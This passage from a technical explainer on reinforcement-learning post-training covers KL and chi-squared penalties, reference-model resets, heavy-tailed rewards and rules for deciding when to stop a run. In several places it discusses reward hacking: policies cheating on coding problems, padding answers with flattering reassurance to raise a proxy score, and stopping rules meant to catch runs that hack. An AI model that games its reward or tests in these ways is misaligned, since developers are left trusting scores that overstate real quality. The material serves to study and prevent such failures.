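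In Becker and colleagues' experiments, GSPO with clipping diverged on both Qwen models they tested it on. This makes GSPO's stability look less general, but it does not refute the original result, because the teams trained different models. An average also hides changes that offset each other. If one token becomes ten times as likely and another becomes a tenth as likely, s does not change.

### Chi-squared penalties

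The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1, penalizes the policy far more heavily than KL does for giving answers that the reference model almost never gives. For example, suppose the reference model uses some phrase in 0.1% of its answers, and the policy gives only those answers, in the same proportions as the reference model. The KL divergence is then ln 1000, or about 6.9, while the chi-squared divergence is 999.

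| Share of answers with the phrase | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 249 |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on this measure. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and true quality under the base policy, which serves as the reference, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

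gain in true quality ≥ (1/r) (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²))

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 4, true quality has risen by at least 1. If the policy then keeps moving until χ² reaches 16 with no further proxy gain, the lower bound falls to −0.5 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

In the RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true score. Training without a penalty lowered this score from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94, with the KL result varying more between seeds. Using a penalty mattered much more than which of the two was used. Both results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true score, which a developer normally could not measure.

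*Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) uses a chi-squared penalty for a different purpose. The method resets the reference to the current policy at every iteration, so the penalty limits only individual updates. Wang argues that KL-based objectives lose their gradient once a policy becomes confident, and reports better results than GRPO, GSPO and DAPO on mathematics, with about five times as much gradient for the same signal. The larger gradient helps while the reward is informative, but it is harmful if the remaining reward differences are errors.

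### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference model can hold back a policy that could still improve. Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) therefore occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's running averages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says this is needed because accumulated KL divergence stalls ordinary RLVR after a few hundred steps.

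NVIDIA's researchers used such resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model through eight successive runs on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions. They reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Compared with the starting model, scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

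The first reset provides the clearest evidence. Extending the first run without a reset caused a sharp drop on Codeforces, a programming benchmark, while a reset with otherwise unchanged settings let validation scores keep rising. Later resets are harder to interpret because they coincided with new data, a changed reward or more rollouts.

It is less clear that the old reference model was the obstacle. The penalty's weight, β, was only 0.0001. With the KL estimate that *Scaling Up RL* uses, the penalty multiplies a token's gradient by β(π_ref/π − 1), while the reward multiplies it by the advantage. For a token that has become more likely than in the reference model, the penalty's factor never exceeds 0.0001 in size. For the factor to reach 1, a token would have to be 10,000 times less likely than in the reference model, and the policy would rarely sample it. The sudden spikes in KL that the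 researchers observed might involve such tokens. But clearing Adam's averages could also explain the recovery, since every reset both cleared them and replaced the reference model.

Resetting the reference policy also removes the limit on how far the policy can move in total. If each stage reaches its optimum, ten stages with penalty β end at π_ref exp(10r/β)/Z, the same policy that one stage with penalty β/10 would reach. In practice, stages stop earlier, and each reset preserves the drift so far. If the split between two ways of solving 17 × 24 has gone from 60–40 to 95–5 by the time of the reset, the penalty then pulls the policy toward 95–5 instead of 60–40.

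Resets therefore make more sense when the reward still distinguishes good answers from bad. With learned rewards, the evidence is mixed. Ackermann and colleagues got most of their improvement from moving the reference, while *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found it safest to restart each round from the original policy.

### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A policy's reward can change a lot even when its KL divergence is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. A policy can then raise its average reward by any amount, with almost no KL divergence, by giving a few extremely high-scoring answers slightly more often.

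For example, suppose the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of getting a reward above t, and the policy raises that chance to 10/t but otherwise answers as before.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are no better than before. If rewards were normally distributed with the same spread, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

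Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models and found little sign of them. Scores from Starling 7B, an open reward model, were roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.03 and the KL divergence by 13.

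Bounded rewards remove the problem, since a checker that gives 0 or 1 cannot produce an enormous score. GRPO partly protects against it even with unbounded rewards, because normalization caps the advantages. The policy would also have to sample an answer with an enormous score first, and in the last row the reference model would produce one about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

The KL penalty is still not sufficient. Kwa and colleagues prove that it works when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Gold scores fell anyway in Gao and colleagues' experiments, probably because the errors were not independent and the answers with the largest errors also tended to be bad. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

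### The cost to useful learning

Several developers have recently dropped the penalty because it slowed learning. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, were trained without one. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version leaves it out. The main danger in such training is the policy moving away from the copy that generated its data. Instability increased in interactions of more than ten turns and was absent in those of fewer than five.

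In theory, a small penalty should hardly reduce final accuracy. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time. The penalty severely limits accuracy only when the reference model's success rate is below about exp(−1/β), which is 1 in 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 1 in 70 billion for β = 0.04. In practice, the penalty is therefore more likely to slow training than to lower the maximum accuracy. Sullivan and Koller's theorem on language drift does imply a lower maximum, but only if the limit on drift also counts corrected answers as drift.

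Penalties can also make learning possible. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports small experiments in which GRPO without a penalty (β = 0) collapsed under sparse rewards, and its error grew during training. The penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest data, so the experiments support limiting each update but are not evidence for using a fixed reference model.

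### Distance in text and distance in consequences

KL divergence measures how unusual an answer is for the reference model, regardless of what the answer does. Suppose the reference model solves a programming problem honestly in 0.1% of its attempts and cheats in another 0.1%. A policy that does either one every time has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the reference model. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.007 in both cases, compared with a reward of 1. A penalty strong enough to prevent the cheating would also prevent the honest solution.

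Small changes in action can also add up to large consequences. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a policy that gives insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy reward that included the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less each time kept the policy's actions close to the base policy's, but pushed the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Policies trained with the best penalties on differences in actions scored about −73,000 to −75,000 on patient health, no better than the base policy's −72,600.

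They then penalized the new policy for reaching different situations from the base policy. They measured the difference by training a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart. With this penalty on both situations and actions, the score improved to −47,600 using chi-squared and −48,900 using KL. A policy trained without any penalty scored −599,000.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of distance are the same, because the answer is the whole outcome. They differ once a model uses tools or acts over many turns. A command that deletes a directory of tests may differ by only one token from a command that lists it. Laidlaw and colleagues' approach would register the missing tests if the second network learns to detect them.

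## Deciding when to stop and when more training still helps

More training can still help after the reward curve goes flat, so a flat curve alone is not enough reason to end the run. In one experiment, a model kept improving on test problems for well over a thousand steps after it had mastered its only training problem.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled every batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled eight answers to each copy. Training on a single geometry problem this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%, while training on 1,209 different problems raised it to 35.9%.

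Another training problem was an algebra question about wind pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually set it up correctly, and its mistakes were usually in the last step, taking the cube root of 2048. Accuracy on each training problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but the average test score rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem.

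After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million sampled answers, the model's reasoning on the sail problem became a mixture of correct calculation and multilingual gibberish. The same happened on the circle problem after about 1,800 steps. The model's reasoning on test problems stayed readable.

Much of the improvement was in formatting. The untrained model often failed to put its final result in the box that the grader checks. The table shows performance on the sail problem over the course of the run.

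| Step | Answers with a boxed result | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

The first 60 steps produced 34 of the 38 points of accuracy gained. Rewarding the model for any readable final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to about 65%. Better formatting doesn't explain the last four points, because the share of boxed answers fell slightly while accuracy rose.

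### What keeps the gradient alive

Wang and colleagues attribute the continued learning to an entropy bonus. The bonus keeps the policy sampling unusual answers, some of which fail, so training accuracy stays slightly below 100%. At 99.9% accuracy, a batch of 128 groups still contains, on average, about one group with both correct and incorrect answers, and the single incorrect answer in that group is enough to produce a full-sized update. In their logs, the reward term's gradient stayed above zero after step 100.

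They then removed parts of the loss, again using the sail problem.

| Parts of the loss | Best MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0% |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4% |
| Reward term | 71.8% |
| Reward term, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% |
| Reward term and entropy bonus | 75.6% |
| All four | 74.8% |

The reward term accounts for most of the gain, and weight decay and the KL penalty add almost nothing. The first row also indicates the measurement error, because with no loss the weights cannot change and the score should have been the untrained model's 36.0%. Each figure is the best from any checkpoint in its run, which favours lucky evaluations. The entropy bonus added about four points in both comparisons, which is no larger than the first row's deviation from 36.0%. The training curves are better evidence that the bonus helps, because without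 it the average score improved little after step 150.

The stored answer used for the reward also had to be sensible. When the researchers changed it from 12.8 to 4, the policy learned to answer 4 and reached only 57.0% on MATH-500, less than with the entropy bonus alone. They suggest, but have not directly tested, that the bonus encourages new ways of reasoning while the reward term suppresses those that fail on the training problem.

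Other models did not behave this way. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to get worse before step 200 in almost every setup. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but kept improving for longer when trained on four or sixteen. The run on 1,209 problems had the opposite mismatch, with training accuracy still rising after 2,000 steps although test scores had stopped improving by about step 1,000. The training reward was therefore a poor guide to when to stop.

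### A KL budget

Under a KL budget, the trainer measures the policy's KL divergence from the starting model and ends the run once the divergence passes a limit, regardless of the reward. The limit usually comes from earlier runs with a similar reward model.

The limit does not have to be very precise if quality follows the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for learned rewards. In the earlier example, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, quality peaked at 55 nats. The peak would be at 245 nats with b = 0.08 and at 20 nats with b = 0.12, but in either case stopping at 55 nats would give more than 80% of the best possible gain.

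The rule is much weaker when a run does not follow that curve, because KL divergence does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. With a reliable checker, there may be no peak. The trainer should also measure KL on held-out prompts, because in the one-problem runs the gibberish would have produced a large divergence on the training problem while test accuracy was still rising.

### A held-out evaluation

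The most direct rule is to test each checkpoint on held-out prompts, with a grader that does not share the reward's biases, and to stop when the score falls. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) automate this in *EvalStop*, a program for clusters that run many training jobs at once. It ends an RLHF run after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint.

The test used a simulator and did not train any language models. About 80% of the simulated jobs were RLHF runs. Some of these improved until the end, while the others peaked in quality 55% to 75% of the way through and then declined because of reward hacking. Precision is the share of stopped jobs in which reward hacking had occurred.

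| Stopping rule | Hacking runs stopped | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the evaluation score | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss has levelled off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| Halfway through every RLHF run | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |

Stopping every RLHF run gives a precision of 57.1%, so 57.1% of RLHF runs must have been hacking. The loss rule had almost the same precision, so it did no better than stopping RLHF runs at random. This result is partly built into the simulator, where the training loss levels off at a similar point in hacking and healthy runs.

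The 1.5% false-positive rate also slightly understates the rate among healthy RLHF runs, which the figures imply is about 2%. Halting every RLHF run should have stopped all the healthy ones, yet that approach has a false-positive rate of only 64.5%, so the calculation evidently also includes the simpler fine-tuning jobs, whose scores seldom fall.

A more serious problem is that real scores often stay flat. If evaluations differ only by random error, any three in a row have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. The chance that a flat run contains at least one such sequence is 77% with ten evaluations and 97% with twenty. The simulated healthy runs kept rising, so they were only a light test of this weakness.

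In the simulator, testing after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%. A trainer who tests often should compare each score with the best so far and stop only if the drop is larger than the likely error. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points on a test of 500 problems and nearly 8 points on a test of 36. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed runs, describes a comparison whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it from 36 samples to 500.

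An evaluation that shares the reward's bias will miss the decline, as OpenAI's user trial did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The trainer also needs a second test set to measure the final result, because the best of twenty noisy scores is usually too high.

### The angle between proxy and true reward

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The trainer must supply an upper limit on how much the proxy and true rewards disagree, but does not have to measure true quality during the run.

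The rule treats a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. Its average reward is a weighted sum over that list, so every reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in which the average rises fastest. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. If the latest change in the policy makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward's direction is at most φ + θ. True quality must rise as long as this total is below 90°, so training continues while

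cos φ > sin θ

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, as a fraction of the maximum possible gain per unit. The rule assumes that this fraction only falls as training proceeds.

Suppose a policy can respond to 17 × 24 with a wrong answer, a plain 408, or 408 followed by paragraphs of reassurance. The proxy rewards for these responses are 0, 0.9 and 1, while their true values are 0, 1 and 0.6. The probabilities of the three responses must add up to 1, so only differences in reward matter. After subtracting the mean from each list, the angle θ between the two lists, treated as vectors, is 29°, and sin θ is 0.48.

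At first, training moves probability from the mistake to both correct answers. This follows the proxy's direction exactly, so cos φ is 1. Once the mistake's probability reaches zero, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace plain answers with reassuring ones, for which cos φ is 0.09. The rule ends training at that point, just before true quality would begin to fall.

The result depends on choosing θ well. Setting θ to 5° would give a threshold of 0.087, so training would continue and quality would fall. Setting it to 80° would raise the threshold to 0.98, and training would end at almost the first deviation from the proxy's direction. Because the rule guards against the worst case, it would stop training at the same point even if users preferred the reassurance. For a real language model, nobody can list every possible answer to compute these angles. A trainer could instead track the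 reward gained per unit of KL divergence, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Agreement between two half-batches

A trainer can also test whether the gradient still contains anything other than noise. This requires splitting each batch into two sets of prompts, keeping every group whole, and computing the reward gradient separately for each half. A push that comes from the reward in general should appear in both halves, while sampling noise should not. If the push's squared size is R times that of the noise in each half, the expected cosine between the two gradients is

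R / (1 + R)

The trainer averages the cosine over many steps and stops when the average is no longer clearly above zero. This calculation must exclude the KL penalty and entropy bonus, because they can push both halves in the same direction even when the rewards carry no information.

The cosine can be very small while the policy is still learning. At the signal strength estimated in *Two Clocks*, R would be below 0.034 for half a batch of 4,096 answers, and the expected cosine would be at most about 0.03. The policies in that paper still failed most held-out problems. Detecting such weak agreement could take many steps.

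Strong agreement between the halves does not prove that the policy is improving either. If a checker always rejects fractions, or a length penalty dominates the advantages, both halves will push the policy in the same wrong direction. The method can help identify a random walk, but the trainer still needs an independent evaluation to tell whether consistent updates are improving the policy.

### Warning signs in the training logs

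A reward curve can flatten for different reasons, and ordinary logs can help identify which one applies. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend checking the spread of rewards within groups and the share of groups with zero variance.

Suppose average accuracy has stalled at 50%. If the policy solves every problem half the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will have equal rewards, and the rest still contain useful comparisons. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the others, every group will have equal rewards, and the policy has nothing to learn from even though it fails half the problems. The log should therefore count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

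| Alongside a flat reward | Likely explanation | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| Many mixed groups | The policy still produces both successes and failures | Checker errors, learning rate |
| Nearly all groups all correct | It has solved the training problems | Harder problems |
| Many groups all wrong | Some problems are out of reach | Easier versions or partial solutions |
| KL rising, entropy steady | It is changing without becoming narrower | Held-out quality and wording |
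| KL rising, entropy falling | It is becoming narrower | Pass@k |
| Gradient norm spiking or steadily growing | Training is becoming unstable | Learning rate, age of the rollouts |

Ghosh and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat showed the clearest signs of narrowing, with the largest rise in KL, a matching fall in entropy, and many groups that no longer gave any reward signal. Gradient norms stayed bounded in every run, so the study did not test whether they can predict a collapse.

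Falling entropy may be comparatively harmless once the reward has levelled off, if a model of training summarizes the whole policy by its average reward. A trainer who cares about alternative solutions has more reason for concern, since Chen and colleagues saw Pass@256 fall for fifteen epochs while accuracy on the same benchmarks barely changed.

Rising entropy can also be a bad sign. In the one-problem runs, entropy and answer length on the training problem rose sharply after about 1,300 steps with the sail problem and 1,700 with the circle problem, shortly before the gibberish appeared. Verma advises checking entropy, reward spread and answer length together when entropy collapses and then rises sharply.

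The fourth diagnostic in *Predictable GRPO* is harder to use at a plateau. It is a ratio of how quickly the training and held-out rewards approach their ceilings, and *Predictable GRPO* treats a lagging held-out reward as a sign of reward hacking. But as the training reward levels off, its rate of change approaches zero and the ratio becomes meaningless. A lag could also have other causes. Both rewards in these experiments came from checking final answers, so the policy could simply be overfitting, or the lag could result from evaluating only every 100 steps. When training reward rises and held-out quality falls, Verma suggests examining each component of the reward and reading the policy's outputs.

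### Restoring a signal on solved problems

When rewards don't differ, a trainer can stop training, but can also change the problems or the sampling so that the policy fails more often.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) start the policy from its own mistakes. A failed solution to 17 × 24 might begin "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58". The method adds this opening to the prompt, and the policy earns a reward only if it corrects the error and reaches 408.

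Researchers sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model never failed on 2,455 problems and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. For each problem in the second set, the researchers cut one failed answer at nine different points and kept the opening from which the model reached a correct answer closest to half the time. They then trained the model with Dr. GRPO, using sixteen rollouts per prompt.

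| Training data | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All of MATH | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| 2,147 new problems, solved about half the time | 44.0% |
| The nearly solved problems, from failed openings | 44.5% |
| The same, with every failed answer cut halfway | 44.3% |

Training on the failed openings recovered about as much signal as training on new problems of medium difficulty. Cutting every failed answer at its midpoint worked nearly as well as searching for the best point and took much less compute, but finding the failures still required 960,000 sampled answers. Adding problems that the model failed more often reduced the average to 42.3%, so including more unsolved problems does not always help.

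Training also changed how the model used partial solutions. When the first 30% of an answer came from a failed attempt, the trained model's accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. A correct opening of the same length raised the trained model's accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original. Training had apparently made the model more likely to depart from an opening, whether or not it was correct.

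Performance peaked after 600 steps, and another 600 steps on the same openings did not improve it. Collecting new failures from the step-600 policy and training on those raised the average by half a point, to 45.0%. Kim and colleagues report this as the peak of the second round, so the gain is at best weak evidence that training on new failures helped.

Yang and colleagues instead ask the policy to write wrong solutions to problems it always solves. Each group combines two of these with six correct rollouts, so the advantages are no longer zero. Compared with plain GRPO on the same problems, this raised the average over eight benchmarks from 28.9 to 31.5 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 38.7 to 41.2 for Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved less, from 25.0 to 25.6.

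The wrong solutions have to contain real errors. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution lowered the 4B model's average to 33.4, well below plain GRPO, probably because GRPO then penalizes all the correct reasoning before the altered answer.

Even with genuine errors, the 4B model did not improve much at mathematics. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 27.4% to 25.5%, and its MATH-500 score did not change. Most of the gain came from two instruction-following tests and GPQA, where the new method scored 40.4% and avoided the loss that plain GRPO had caused. For this model, wrong solutions seem to have helped preserve other abilities more than they improved competition mathematics.

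Liang and colleagues' exploratory sampling also produces failures. After a short normal opening, half the rollouts choose each token uniformly from the few most likely candidates. The method beat plain GRPO by 15 points on AIME 2025, but this gain did not carry over to the stricter set of solved problems used by Yang and colleagues. In that setting, it averaged 36.8 over the eight benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, below plain GRPO, and only 17.4 with Llama.

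The simplest choice is to move to new problems, if suitable ones are available. The comparison by Kim and colleagues suggests choosing problems the policy solves about half the time. A trainer who cares more about Pass@k could use Bayesian Boundary Gating to favour harder ones. All these methods depend on a reliable checker. If a learned reward has begun to give worse answers higher scores, a larger signal would only speed up the decline, so the trainer should collect new comparisons first.

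### A worked decision

In a hypothetical RLVR run with 128 problems per batch and eight rollouts per problem, the training reward is 97% at step 800. Since step 500, accuracy on 500 held-out problems has stayed flat at about 71%, and entropy has fallen from 0.30 to 0.12.

The trainer should pause the run and first check whether accuracy is really flat. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints might be 2 points, enough to hide a useful gain. Eight attempts per problem would reduce it to about 0.7. Suppose the larger test gives 71.2% at step 500 and 71.5% at step 800, and that the later checkpoint solves 15 problems at least once that the earlier one never solved, but never solves 35 that the earlier one did. Average accuracy has not measurably improved, and the policy can probably solve a narrower range of problems than before.

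Next, the trainer should look at the 3% of answers that still fail. If every problem has a 97% success rate, 78% of groups will be all correct, leaving about 28 mixed groups in each batch. If the policy always solves most problems and never solves the others, there will be almost no mixed groups. If the logs are close to the first case, the trainer should read perhaps fifty of the failed answers. A checker that wrongly fails 2% of correct answers would account for about two thirds of these failures, and would need repair before any further training.

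If most of the failures are genuine, it is best to end this run and return to step 500. The one-problem experiment is a poor reason to continue, because its late gains appeared in held-out scores and depended on an entropy bonus that kept the policy producing varied failures. In this run, 300 extra steps have produced no measurable gain and reduced the number of problems the policy can solve. Replacing the reference model with the step-800 policy would make that narrowing harder to undo.

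The policy may still be able to learn from better data. The trainer could run two 200-step branches from step 500, one on harder problems or failed openings and the other on the original problems with a small entropy bonus. Before starting, they should set a success criterion, for instance a gain of at least 2 points in held-out accuracy with no fall in Pass@8. A branch that meets it should also beat the step-500 checkpoint on a second test set. If neither branch passes both tests, the trainer should release the step-500 checkpoint.
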